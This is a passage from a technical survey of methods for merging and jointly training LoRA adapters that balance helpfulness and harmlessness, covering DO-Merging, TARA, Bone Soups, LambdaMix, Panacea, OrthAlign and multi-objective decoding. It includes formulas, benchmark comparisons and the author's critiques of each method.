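The weights leading to one output form a row in the notation used here (and a column in theirs). In the example, the top row of $H$ has magnitude 1 and direction $(1,0)$, while the top row of $S$ has magnitude 4.24 and direction $(-0.71,-0.71)$. The directions sum to $(0.29,-0.71)$ and the magnitudes to 5.24. Multiplying these sums together and scaling by $\lambda=0.5$ gives the merged row, $(0.77,-1.85)$. The recipe request then gets +0.77 and the bomb request −1.09, so the model correctly answers the first and refuses the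 second.

This assumes that a larger magnitude is an accident of training and not a sign of importance. The method can fail when an adapter hardly changes some output. Suppose the bottom row of $S$ were $(0,0.01)$ instead of zero. Its direction would be $(0,1)$, which counts as much as the helpfulness adapter's $(1,0)$. The merged row would then be about $(0.5,0.5)$, making the 0.01 change about fifty times larger.

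Before separating the two parts, DO-Merging also makes the updates more orthogonal. It perturbs each adapter's LoRA factors, using gradient descent to reduce their overlap with the other adapters' factors and a penalty to keep the changes small. This needs no data. Developers can instead impose orthogonality during training, but published adapters usually are not orthogonal.

Zheng and colleagues compared methods on LoRA adapters, with these average scores:

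| Model and tasks | Base model | Specialists | Plain addition | TIES | KnOTS | TSVM | DO-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | 48.06 | 88.13 | 74.06 | 73.11 | 75.39 | 76.19 | 77.88 |
| T5-base, eight language tasks | 75.7 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen-14B, three benchmarks | 67.09 | 72.07 | 66.41 | 67.46 | 68.08 | 67.58 | 69.10 |

DO-Merging has the highest average in each row. On T5-base, though, most of its advantage over plain addition comes from MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 75.8 and plain addition scored 55.2. The average gain on the other seven tasks is only about 1 point.

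When each step was used alone on the image tasks, orthogonalisation raised the score from 74.06 to 76.90, and separating magnitude from direction raised it to 74.93. On the larger ViT-L/14, the two steps helped about equally. Differences in magnitude may therefore matter less than Zheng and colleagues suggest, at least for the smaller model.

The Qwen-14B result is the most relevant to alignment. Its three adapters were for general knowledge, truthful answers and BBQ, a test of social bias. The BBQ adapter alone raised the BBQ score from 80.69 to 93.53. Merging all three with DO-Merging kept a third of that gain, for a score of 84.99, while plain addition produced a score of 78.24, below the original model's. The test doesn't measure refusals, but losing two thirds of an adapter's gain would be serious if that adapter were for safety.

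### Outlier weights and layer-wise rank

Of the merging methods in this section, only RESM was designed for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The results above for TIES, TSVM, KnOTS and DO-Merging come mainly from classification and other standard benchmarks, and those for DARE from instruction following, mathematics and code. (RESM's scores belong with the comparison of separate and joint training.)

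Yang and colleagues built RESM by making two changes to TSVM. They multiply the strengths $S^{(i)}$ of each update by a weight $\alpha_i$, and they decide layer by layer how many pieces to keep.

For each adapter, the absolute changes larger than $\mu+3\sigma$ are added up over all rows of its update, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute changes in each row. An adapter's share of the total is $\alpha_i$. This assumes that unusually large changes reflect the objective, while small ones are mostly noise from inconsistent preference labels.

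The RESM paper says its outlier-based weights stop large updates from dominating, but the formula seems to do the opposite. If a safety update has the same pattern of sizes as a helpfulness update but is three times as large, its outliers are also three times as large, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the updates' strengths by these weights increases their ratio from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1. A developer using RESM should probably rescale the adapters to similar sizes first.

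The number of pieces for a layer of width $d$ is

$$k=\lfloor d\,(0.2+0.6\,\Omega)\rfloor,$$

where $\Omega$ is the fraction of entries that changed by less than 0.1. Layers with few large changes keep more pieces. This has no effect on an ordinary LoRA adapter. For a layer of width 4,096, $k$ lies between 819 and 3,276, whereas a rank-16 update has at most 16 pieces to keep. Even for full fine-tuning, if changes usually stay within the 0.002 that Yu and colleagues observed, $\Omega$ is 1 in every layer and $k$ is the same everywhere. The threshold of 0.1 would have to be much lower for the rank to adapt.

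### Choosing a weight for every rank-1 direction

Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, treat merging as a multi-objective optimisation problem. A rank-$r$ adapter is a sum of $r$ rank-1 directions, each a column $b_{ij}$ of $B$ times the matching row $a_{ij}^\top$ of $A$. Their method, TARA, gives each direction its own weight instead of using one mixing weight per adapter:

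$$W(\phi)=W_0+\sum_i\sum_j\phi_{ij}\,b_{ij}a_{ij}^\top.$$

A second variant does the same with the shared directions of KnOTS. They use the extra weights because adding whole updates can cancel directions that only one task needs, and because tasks are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. The directions that matter also change with the preference weights.

TARA learns the weights $\phi$ by minimising

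$$\Psi=\alpha\log\sum_i\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_i\,\lvert f_i(W(\phi))-z_i\rvert}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on task $i$, $z_i$ is the loss with only that task's adapter, and $\mu_i$ is the task's preference weight. For small $\alpha$, this is close to the largest weighted shortfall, so the optimiser concentrates on whichever task is doing worst. That can find trade-offs that a weighted sum misses. Take models A, C and D from the invented table of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, at (9, 2), (6, 5) and (4, 8). C never has the highest weighted sum. But measured from the best score on each objective, its largest shortfall is 3, compared with 6 for A and 5 for D, so with equal preference weights this criterion picks C.

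The experiments used $\alpha=1$, which is much closer to an average. With six equally weighted three-way classification tasks, the losses are small enough that no task can count more than about 1.2 times as much as another.

The results are strong on average, again as percentages of the specialists' accuracy:

| Method | Eight image tasks (ViT-B/32) | Six sentence-pair tasks (Llama-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
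| Plain addition | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 68.0 | 75.2 |
| AdaMerging | 70.0 | 78.7 |
| TARA, shared directions | 76.3 | 80.3 |

These percentages aren't comparable with DO-Merging's scores, which are absolute and come from different adapters. AdaMerging is the fairest baseline because, like TARA, it learns its weights from data. TARA outperforms it by 6.3 points on images and 1.6 on language.

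In TARA, "preference" means a weight on a task, not a human judgement about responses, and none of the tasks concerns helpfulness or safety. As these weights changed, TARA traced a smooth trade-off between recognising traffic signs and recognising house numbers. The comparison shows each of the other methods as a single point, although a developer could also vary the mixing weights in plain addition.

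TARA's loss is a bigger obstacle to using it for alignment. To avoid needing labels, Jeong, Lee and Yoon use the entropy of the model's predictions as $f_i$, so minimising it makes the model more confident, whether or not its answers are correct. On MNLI, TARA kept only 46.8% of the specialist's accuracy, compared with 67.3% for plain addition. A safety adapter could make this worse, because a model that opens every reply with the same refusal has very low entropy there. To combine helpfulness and harmlessness adapters, TARA would need a different loss, such as one based on reward-model scores for the merged model's responses.

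More elaborate merging often brings little benefit on language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on four open-weight models, using twelve fine-tuned checkpoints per model and sixteen benchmarks. Plain addition was the only method that reliably improved on the base model. The checkpoints had overlapping or conflicting objectives, so they resemble alignment adapters more than models trained on eight separate image datasets do. Ordinary merging may also damage the geometric structure of the pretrained weights, a problem that none of the methods above addresses. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (2026) describes this as the argument behind another method, OrthoMerge.

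### How helpfulness and harmlessness adapters differ

The choice of remedy depends on whether real alignment adapters differ mainly in size or in direction. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) offers some evidence from 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The most relevant ones were trained with DPO on HH-RLHF with the preferences reversed, so one group learned to prefer harmful responses and the other unhelpful ones. Both groups used rank 8 and the same settings, and were trained for 50 to 2,000 steps.

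In a pilot with six adapters, the objective could be identified from the shape of an update but not from its size, which grew with training time and was the same for both objectives after the same number of steps. One measure of shape is the stable rank, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, which is 1 if an update has a single direction and higher if several directions have similar strength. In the main experiment, a classifier using size, shape and direction separated the two groups perfectly, but the test set had only five adapters.

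Paul also looked for the main axes of variation among the flattened updates. The largest accounted for 20.6% of the variance and completely separated the updates by objective, but was unrelated to training time. A second axis followed training time but not the objective.

A developer may be able to reduce the difference in size between the two adapters' updates by training both with the same method and number of steps, then check the result by comparing their norms layer by layer before merging. If the norms match, DO-Merging's separation of magnitudes has less to correct, and overlapping directions become the main concern. But using the same number of steps may not produce matching norms for every dataset, especially if one objective is much easier to learn.

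Paul's results are less informative about whether the directions conflict. The analysis subtracts the average update before finding the axes, so two groups at opposite ends of an axis can still share a large component. The adapters also learned reversed preferences, and Paul didn't merge any of them. A more direct test would be to train adapters on the normal preferences, measure the overlap between their strongest input and output directions, and check whether it predicts over-refusal after merging.

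## Training adapters so that they combine well

The merging methods covered so far combine adapters that are already trained. But a developer who plans to combine two objectives can prepare for the merge during training and still let users change the balance between the objectives afterwards.

The two-parameter example from the section on rewarded soups shows why this might help. As the preference weight on the first reward falls from 1 to 0, the ideal model moves along a curve from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.8) to (1, 1). A rewarded soup can only produce models on the straight line between the two specialists, but different training could produce a line whose middle is much closer to the curve.

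### Blending the rewards before training

*Bone Soups* uses a weighted sum of all the rewards in every training run. With two objectives, one run maximises $\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2$ and the other $(1-\beta)r_1+\beta r_2$, where $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1. With $n$ objectives, each run's main reward has weight $\beta$, and the remaining weight is split equally among the others. The developer stores one adapter per run, as in a rewarded soup.

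Since no adapter now stands for a single objective, a user's preference weights $\mu$ need converting into mixing weights $\lambda$. If the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ (unrelated to the LoRA factor $B$) contain the blends, the conversion is

$$\mu=\mathbf{B}\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\mathbf{B}^{-1}\mu.$$

With $\beta=0.6$, a user with preference weights (0.6, 0.4) gets the first adapter alone. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give an equal mixture, and (1, 0) gives mixing weights of 3 and −2, which extrapolates well beyond the first adapter.

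In the two-parameter example, the two runs end at about (0.14, 0.73) and (0.27, 0.86). Their equal average, (0.21, 0.79), is almost exactly the ideal point. Its average reward is −0.8003, compared with −0.8 for the ideal point and −1.25 for the rewarded soup. Extrapolation does worse at the ends of the range. For a user who cares only about the first reward, it scores −0.27, whereas the first specialist scores 0. Weights of 3 and −2 also amplify independent random errors from the two runs by a factor of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. A larger $\beta$ reduces both problems but brings the method closer to an ordinary soup. *Bone Soups* picks $\beta$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training with each value for 20% of the full number of steps and comparing hypervolumes.

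The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness used rank-64 LoRA adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, trained with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts and a public reward model for each objective. *Bone Soups* reached a hypervolume of 1.24, against 1.06 for rewarded soups (larger is better). When a user's preference changed, both scores moved in the right direction for every pair of preferences tested, compared with 84% of pairs for rewarded soups. Some of the gain may come from a step after merging, in which *Bone Soups* moves the model 10% to 50% further from its starting weights. This step alone improved the Pareto front on the same task. The paper describes it only for its own method, although a rewarded soup could use it too.

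*Bone Soups* compares its front with joint training only on question answering, using LoRA adapters for T5-large and rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. The front came close to the jointly trained models when trading factuality against relevance, and beat them on the other two pairs of rewards. Unlike in the quadratic example, the extrapolated ends also outperformed the real specialists on the specialists' own rewards. *Bone Soups* attributes this to more stable training. In the factuality run, for example, training on a single reward raised the KL divergence faster and triggered early stopping sooner.

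The exact blend seems to matter less than whether the adapters are blended at all. *Bone Soups* also tested eight randomly chosen matrices, and all eight ranked above rewarded soups on all three pairs of question-answering objectives. The conversion step matters more. When the blended adapters were merged without this step, using $\lambda=\mu$, they did worse than a rewarded soup on factuality and completeness, probably because a user who asks for (1, 0) then gets only the 60/40 model.

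### Training the mixtures themselves

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, train a single model for many preferences at once. At each training step, the model generates responses conditioned on some preference weights $\mu$, and the update increases the sum of rewards weighted by $\mu$. The weights can be supplied as text in the prompt or used to combine learned parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that feeds them into the attention layers. At inference, the user can supply new weights without further training. Wang and colleagues report that their models dominate existing methods on two summarisation datasets, but this provides little evidence about refusals.

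Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, apply the idea to LoRA. Their method, LambdaMix, has one adapter per objective and uses the user's preference weights directly as mixing weights:

$$W(\mu)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i\mu_iB_iA_i.$$

This is the same formula as for a rewarded soup with $\lambda=\mu$. Only the training differs:

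1. Choose preference weights $\mu$ and mix the adapters accordingly.
2. Generate eight responses to each prompt with the mixed model, and score each response on every objective.
3. Standardise each reward within the group of eight, so that a reward with a larger scale doesn't dominate, and add the results using the weights $\mu$.
4. Update both adapters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely, with a KL penalty.

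Each adapter learns from responses that the two produced together, and can learn from both rewards. Training therefore fits the adapters to each other instead of specializing each one independently.

LambdaMix covers few mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. It rotates through four preferences: all helpfulness, all harmlessness, an equal split and one random choice. All four start at an equal split and then spread out. By the schedule's formula, the two extreme preferences put 99% of the weight on one objective after 40 of the 500 updates. Roughly half of the training is then close to specialist training, and a quarter is joint training at an equal split. A 70/30 balance still relies on interpolation, but between adapters that have learned to work well together at an equal split.

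Karouzos and Aletras compared several methods on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using reward models from the Safe RLHF project. All of them used LoRA. The hypervolumes, on rescaled scores where larger is better, were:

| Model | No adapter | Interpolated specialists | Five runs at fixed preferences | Preference in the prompt | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.367 | 0.624 | 0.463 | 0.440 | 0.763 |
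| Qwen3-4B | 0.620 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.685 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.697 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.796 | 0.855 |

The five runs at fixed preferences include both specialists and three jointly trained models. On the Qwen models, interpolating between the specialists was about as good as making all five runs, and LambdaMix was clearly better than either. On Olmo, a method that routes between adapters beat LambdaMix. LambdaMix needed 32,000 generated responses, compared with 64,000 for two specialists and 160,000 for the five runs.

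The Olmo figures for interpolation are hard to trust. The two endpoints of the interpolation should be the same specialists that appear among the five runs, so their helpfulness should differ by at most 0.53 points, the largest gap between any of those runs. Instead, helpfulness changes steadily by 2.95 points from one endpoint to the other.

Changing the preferences during training also probably doesn't explain all of LambdaMix's lead over joint training. In one control on Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras kept the LambdaMix architecture but fixed both the mixture and the reward weights at 50/50, which amounts to ordinary joint training with two adapters. The control's hypervolume was 0.820, so it had about 60% of LambdaMix's advantage over the five runs. The extra adapter and the initialization could each be part of the reason. LambdaMix draws the entries of $A$ from between −0.35 and 0.35,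 whereas PEFT's default range for a layer with 4,096 inputs is about 23 times narrower. If the five runs used the default, their updates would have grown much more slowly at the low learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

The controls are better evidence about steering because they share an architecture and initialization. With full LambdaMix training, changing the preference moved helpfulness by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98. When Karouzos and Aletras held the mixture, the reward weights or both fixed, neither score moved by more than 0.18. Evidently, a model has to train with different mixtures for different goals before the mixing weights have much effect.

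LambdaMix didn't do best on every task. When the task was rewriting comments to hide personal details, standard LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.386 on Qwen3.5-9B, below the 0.419 of plain interpolation, although a version without per-reward standardisation reached 0.438. None of the tests measured over-refusal, and one example suggests they should have. When asked about popular manipulation techniques in marketing, the model at full harmlessness refused and offered ethical strategies instead. At full helpfulness it explained how shops use inflated "original" prices, which most people would consider an acceptable answer.

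### Preference weights as singular values

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the whole range of preferences into a single adapter. They write the weight update in the form of an SVD and reserve one singular value for each objective:

$$W=W_0+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_ju_jv_j^\top+s\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^\top.$$

The first sum has $k=8$ learned directions that all preferences share. The second has one direction per objective, whose strength is the user's preference weight times a learned scale $s$. Each weight matrix has its own $s$, because the learned singular values were often between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ and an unscaled preference weight would have dominated them. Fixed scales gave much worse Pareto fronts.

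For each training batch, Panacea draws a random $\mu$, inserts it into every adapted matrix, and optimizes the matching combination of objectives by supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. The developer stores one set of directions, singular values and scales, and changes the preference at inference by overwriting $m$ numbers per matrix, where $m$ is two if the objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. In effect, Panacea is a shared rank-8 adapter plus a rank-1 adapter for each objective, all trained together.

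Zhong and colleagues tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness with the BeaverTails dataset and 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that had already learned to follow instructions:

| Model and training | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1, RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| LLaMA-2, RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| LLaMA-1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| LLaMA-2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |

These values are hypervolumes, calculated from reward scores for RLHF and from the model's accuracy in ranking labelled pairs for DPO, so only values in the same row can be compared. Panacea's advantage is large with RLHF and small with DPO. A developer who trains alignment adapters with DPO might therefore gain little from Panacea, though ranking accuracy may be a less sensitive measure than reward scores.

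On LLaMA-1 with RLHF, Panacea also produced a better front than eleven models that Zhong and colleagues trained separately, one for each preference. They suggest that what the model learns for one preference helps with the others. This is plausible, but the result also means that the eleven models fell short of the best possible for their own rewards, so they are a poor measure of what good joint training can achieve.

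Panacea proves that its method recovers the entire Pareto front, but the proof assumes that the adapter can represent the best model for every preference, which is most of what needs to be proved. For two objectives, changing $\mu$ moves Panacea's weights along a straight line, as in a rewarded soup or LambdaMix. The assumption fails in the two-parameter example because the ideal models lie on a curve. Training can still find a much better line than the one between the specialists.

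Panacea scored below plain interpolation on all four models in Karouzos and Aletras's comparison, and barely above the model with no adapter (0.691 against 0.685 on Qwen3.5-9B). But their version started with its singular values and preference scale at zero. With the default learning rate and 500 updates, the scale could have reached only about 0.0005, so $\mu$ would have had almost no effect. These settings probably explain the poor result more than the method does.

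### Keeping a new objective away from an old one

Another approach is to train on the objectives in sequence and prevent each new update from disturbing the earlier ones. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the new update during training, whereas post-hoc orthogonalisation rotates updates after training.

The developer first trains a LoRA update for safety and decomposes it with an SVD. Its strongest output directions have the most effect on safety, and the remaining ones have little. Training for helpfulness then projects every gradient onto a chosen set of those remaining directions:

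$$\Delta W_{\text{new}}=P\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}},\qquad P=\hat U\hat U^\top,$$

where the columns of $\hat U$ are the permitted directions. To decide how many to permit, OrthAlign imagines a bad case. It raises the last $k$ singular values to the average of the strongest ones, measures how much the safety reward changes, and picks the largest $k$ for which the change stays within a tolerance.

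Protecting a safety adapter can also preserve its mistakes, because helpfulness training can no longer correct an over-cautious safety update if the correction needs the same directions. In the toy example from the previous section, the safety update $S$ changes only the first output, which determines whether the model answers or refuses. OrthAlign would stop the helpfulness update $H$ from changing that output, so its value for the recipe request would be −3, a stronger refusal than the −2 from plain addition.

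Lin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out a loss of safety either. Their main theorem limits how much the safety score can rise after a new update, but the concern is how far it can fall. Their assumptions do exclude a fall, to second order, but only by requiring that the safety score never curves downwards. The score normally does curve downwards when training has just pushed it close to a maximum.

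The measured results are better than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained a LLaMA-3 model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, with these percentages:

| Method | Harmless responses (AdvBench) | Helpfulness win rate (AlpacaEval) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Rewarded soups | 56.2 | 60.0 | 64.6 |
| KnOTS | 82.3 | 63.7 | 61.8 |
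| DPO | 52.7 | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| MODPO | 56.5 | 71.4 | 65.8 |
| OrthAlign | 87.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |

OrthAlign kept far more of the safety training than ordinary DPO did, with almost no loss on the other two objectives. MODPO, the multi-objective version of DPO and the closest thing here to a joint baseline, also ended up much less safe than OrthAlign. In a separate test with two objectives, adding OrthAlign's projection to MODPO raised its harmlessness from 48.5% to 79.3% and its win rate from 68.0% to 71.0%. However, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. AlpacaEval would reveal refusals of ordinary questions, but probably not refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

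OrthAlign produces a single model. The developer sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness before training, through the tolerance, and Lin and colleagues describe no way for a user to adjust it at inference. In their tests of fixed ranks, giving helpfulness 26 directions instead of 12 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%. Most of the extra directions brought no clear gain, since the win rate only fluctuated between about 64% and 66% from 14 directions upwards.

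### Changing only the training schedule

*Come Together, But Not Right Now* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoTo, which needs no information about the other objectives. CoTo trains an ordinary LoRA adapter but randomly switches off its update in some layers at each step. The probability that a layer is active rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 75% of training and then stays at 1. Without CoTo, the top third of the layers accounted for 69% of the adapter's effect in one vision model. CoTo spreads the learning more evenly across layers. Zhuang and colleagues argue that models which tolerate missing layers are also easier to connect by a straight line between their weights along which the loss stays low.

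They merged LLaMA-2 adapters for seven language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested the result on those tasks and two others. None of the tasks involved alignment. The average accuracies were:

| Model and merging method | Ordinary LoRA | With CoTo |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, averaged factors | 47.17% | 58.53% |
| 7B, averaged updates | 56.84% | 56.66% |
| 13B, averaged factors | 49.86% | 66.84% |
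| 13B, averaged updates | 69.35% | 67.05% |

The rise from 47.17% to 58.53% applies only to averaging the LoRA factors, which creates the cross terms described earlier. When the merge averages the weight updates instead, CoTo makes no difference on the smaller model and slightly hurts the larger one. So CoTo mostly repairs damage that a developer can avoid by averaging the updates. This fits the formula for the gap between the two averages, since the gap shrinks as the factors become more alike. On an image task, Zhuang and colleagues found that CoTo adapters from different random seeds ended up closer together.

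CoTo may still be worth using with more elaborate merging. It raised the 7B average from 62.21% to 67.19% when used with LoRA-LEGO, a method that groups similar rank-1 pieces before merging. CoTo also cut LoRA training time by about 7%. But Zhuang and colleagues took the results for ordinary LoRA from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could account for some of the gains.

### Adding an objective later

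Preparing for a merge can cost a developer one of the main advantages of separate adapters, which is adding a new objective with one more training run:

| Method | Training for two objectives | What the developer stores | How a user's preference enters | Adding a third objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, with or without CoTo | Two independent runs | Two adapters | As mixing weights | One new run |
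| Bone Soup | Two runs on blended rewards, plus short trials | Two adapters | As $\lambda=\mathbf{B}^{-1}\mu$ | New runs for all adapters |
| LambdaMix | One joint run | Two adapters | As mixing weights | A new joint run |
| Panacea | One joint run | One adapter | As singular values | A new joint run |
| OrthAlign | Two runs in sequence | One model | Not at all | One new, restricted run |

Adding a new objective to Bone Soup might not require retraining the two old adapters. A developer could keep them and train a third on a blend that weights each old objective at 0.2 and the new one at 0.6. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ would still be invertible, so preferences could still be converted to mixing weights. However, the old adapters would not have been trained on the new reward, and *Bone Soups* didn't test this approach.

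Adding an objective is harder with LambdaMix and Panacea because their parts were trained together. A developer could freeze the existing LambdaMix adapters and train a third while varying the mixture, but the first two couldn't adjust to the new one. Panacea's shared directions would have the same problem. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives and leave larger numbers to future work.

One LambdaMix run used as many generated responses as training one specialist. If a run with three objectives needed no more responses than a run with two, retraining to add a third objective would take about as many as training a new adapter for a soup. The developer would have to repeat the safety tests either way, because a new adapter can interfere with the old ones. Separate training has a stronger advantage when different teams own the objectives, or when the original data and reward models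 are no longer available.

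## Combining adapter outputs: decoding mixtures and LoRA experts with routers

The methods so far all produce one fixed set of weights for each preference. A developer can instead keep the adapters separate and combine their outputs as the model generates text, either at the end of the network or inside each layer. This takes more computation per answer, but it lets the balance between the adapters change between requests, or even between words.

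### Multiplying next-token probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the models at the last step, where each one assigns a probability to every possible next token. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), raises each model's probability to the power of that objective's preference weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token $s$ with the largest product:

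$$\arg\max_s \prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{\mu_i}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the preference weights $\mu_i$ add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log-probabilities.

Suppose that a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model are starting a reply to the convenience-store request from the first section, with only three possible first tokens. The probabilities are invented, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1:

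| First token | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Plain average | Product, equal weights | Product, 0.8 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| "In" (as in "In the game, ...") | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

A plain average selects "Sure", to which the harmlessness model assigns a very low probability. The product selects "In", which is fairly likely under both models, because one very low probability is enough to keep a token from being chosen. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness the choice changes to "Sure", and with 0.8 on harmlessness it changes to "Sorry".

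The product also gives more influence to whichever model is more certain. If the helpfulness model answers a trafficking request 60% of the time and the harmlessness model answers it 1% of the time, a plain average answers about 30% of the time and an equally weighted product answers 11% of the time. But an over-cautious harmlessness model that refuses a recipe request 99% of the time has just as much influence.

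### Why the product is the right combination

The rule follows from the KL penalty in RLHF. As the section on training adapters explained, the best model for reward $R_i$ with penalty coefficient $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(R_i(x,y)/\beta)$. Multiplying several such models gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{\mu_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \mu_i R_i(x,y)\Big),$$

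because the powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ add up to 1. The right-hand side is the best model for the weighted sum of the rewards, so the product of perfectly trained specialists is exactly what perfect joint training would produce. The exponents are the user's preference weights themselves, whereas the right mixing weights in a rewarded soup also depend on curvature. This does require the same $\beta$ in every run. If the harmlessness run used half the coefficient, its reward would count double.

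Shi and colleagues also show why some penalty is necessary. Suppose there are four possible responses. The first scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the second has the opposite scores. The third is a good compromise that scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each specialist always produces the response that scores highest on its own reward and gives the others zero probability, so no way of combining the specialists can distinguish the third response from the fourth. A KL penalty keeps some probability on every response, and more on the better ones.

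A weak KL penalty leaves the compromise response with very little probability. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, and a reference model that assigns the responses equal probability, a perfectly trained specialist would give the compromise $e^{-500}$ times the probability of its most likely response. Real training stops long before that point, but specialists trained too hard on one reward probably work poorly with this method.

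The exact result applies to whole responses, but MOD chooses one token at a time. This can go wrong when both models give a token high probability but continue it in opposite ways. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of replying "Perhaps" and a 60% chance of starting with "I". After "I", the helpfulness model nearly always continues with "can" and the harmlessness model with "can't", so each gives the other's reply a total probability of only 1%. Choosing token by token starts with "I", since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and both of the remaining replies are then very unlikely under one of the models. Taking the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each whole reply would favour "Perhaps" by a factor of about five. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality. Their algorithm can track several candidate responses at once, which should help, but their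 experiments tracked only one.

They also bound the loss when the specialists are imperfect, and this bound grows with the largest error in the log-probability of any response. These errors can accumulate over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token could become 5 over a 500-token answer, and the bound would then guarantee very little.

### When merging weights falls short

Shi and colleagues prove that the second hypothesis behind rewarded soups, Pareto optimality, can fail under the usual KL penalty. In their counterexample, a two-layer network chooses between three responses, each with its own reward. Averaging the three specialists with mixing weights $\lambda_i$ gives the responses scores of $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$ before the softmax, because averaging multiplies both layers by $\lambda_i$. (Averaging LoRA factors squares the mixing weights for the same reason.)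 For preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the differences between the best model's scores must match the differences between these weights. The smallest mixing weights that achieve this are 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39, but the weights in an average must add up to 1.

So no average of the specialists is optimal for this user. But a developer can reach the optimum exactly by dropping the requirement that the mixing weights add up to 1. The theorem also doesn't establish how often such cases arise in large models, or how much they reduce the reward.

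A second argument uses a symmetry of attention layers. These layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so reversing the signs of both leaves the output unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. MOD was unaffected, while weight averaging became noticeably worse. Before the reversal, the two methods had performed about equally well. This failure can't happen with ordinary LoRA adapters, because reversing the sign of $W_0+\Delta W$ would take an update of $-2W_0-\Delta W$, which has far too high a rank for an adapter.

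Averaging the specialists' weights gives the same result as MOD, which averages their scores, if the specialists differ only in the final linear layer. This is because averaging that layer's weights also averages the scores it produces.

### Results for multi-objective decoding

The main alignment experiment used PPO on HH-RLHF prompts to train separate LLaMA-2-7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. To save memory, Shi and colleagues either loaded several LoRA adapters on one base model or spread the models over several machines, so at least some of the specialists were probably adapters. MOD had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups for each pair of objectives, but it did worse than joint training when trading harmlessness against humour.

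With all three objectives weighted equally, the weighted reward was 0.44 for MOD and 0.39 for rewarded soups. The MOD paper describes this as a 12.8% improvement, but percentages mean little for reward scores because their zero point is arbitrary. MOD had the higher weighted reward for seven of ten mixed preferences, and the other three all put a weight of at least 0.4 on helpfulness. In all ten cases, MOD's answers scored lower on helpfulness and higher on harmlessness and humour, so neither method was better on all three objectives. The same preference weights evidently give a more cautious model when a developer mixes outputs than when they mix model parameters.

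In a second experiment, they trained Alpaca-7B with DPO on a 10,000-example dataset from the PKU-SafeRLHF project, once with labels for the better answer and once with labels for the safer one. MOD's Pareto front was generally above that of rewarded soups but slightly behind that of MODPO, which trains on both objectives jointly. Of their tests, this one comes closest to comparing separate and joint training, but it used only 200 prompts.

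MOD needs models that share a tokenizer, not an architecture, so it can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed three fully fine-tuned Tülu 2 models:

| Model | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM) | Toxic output (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
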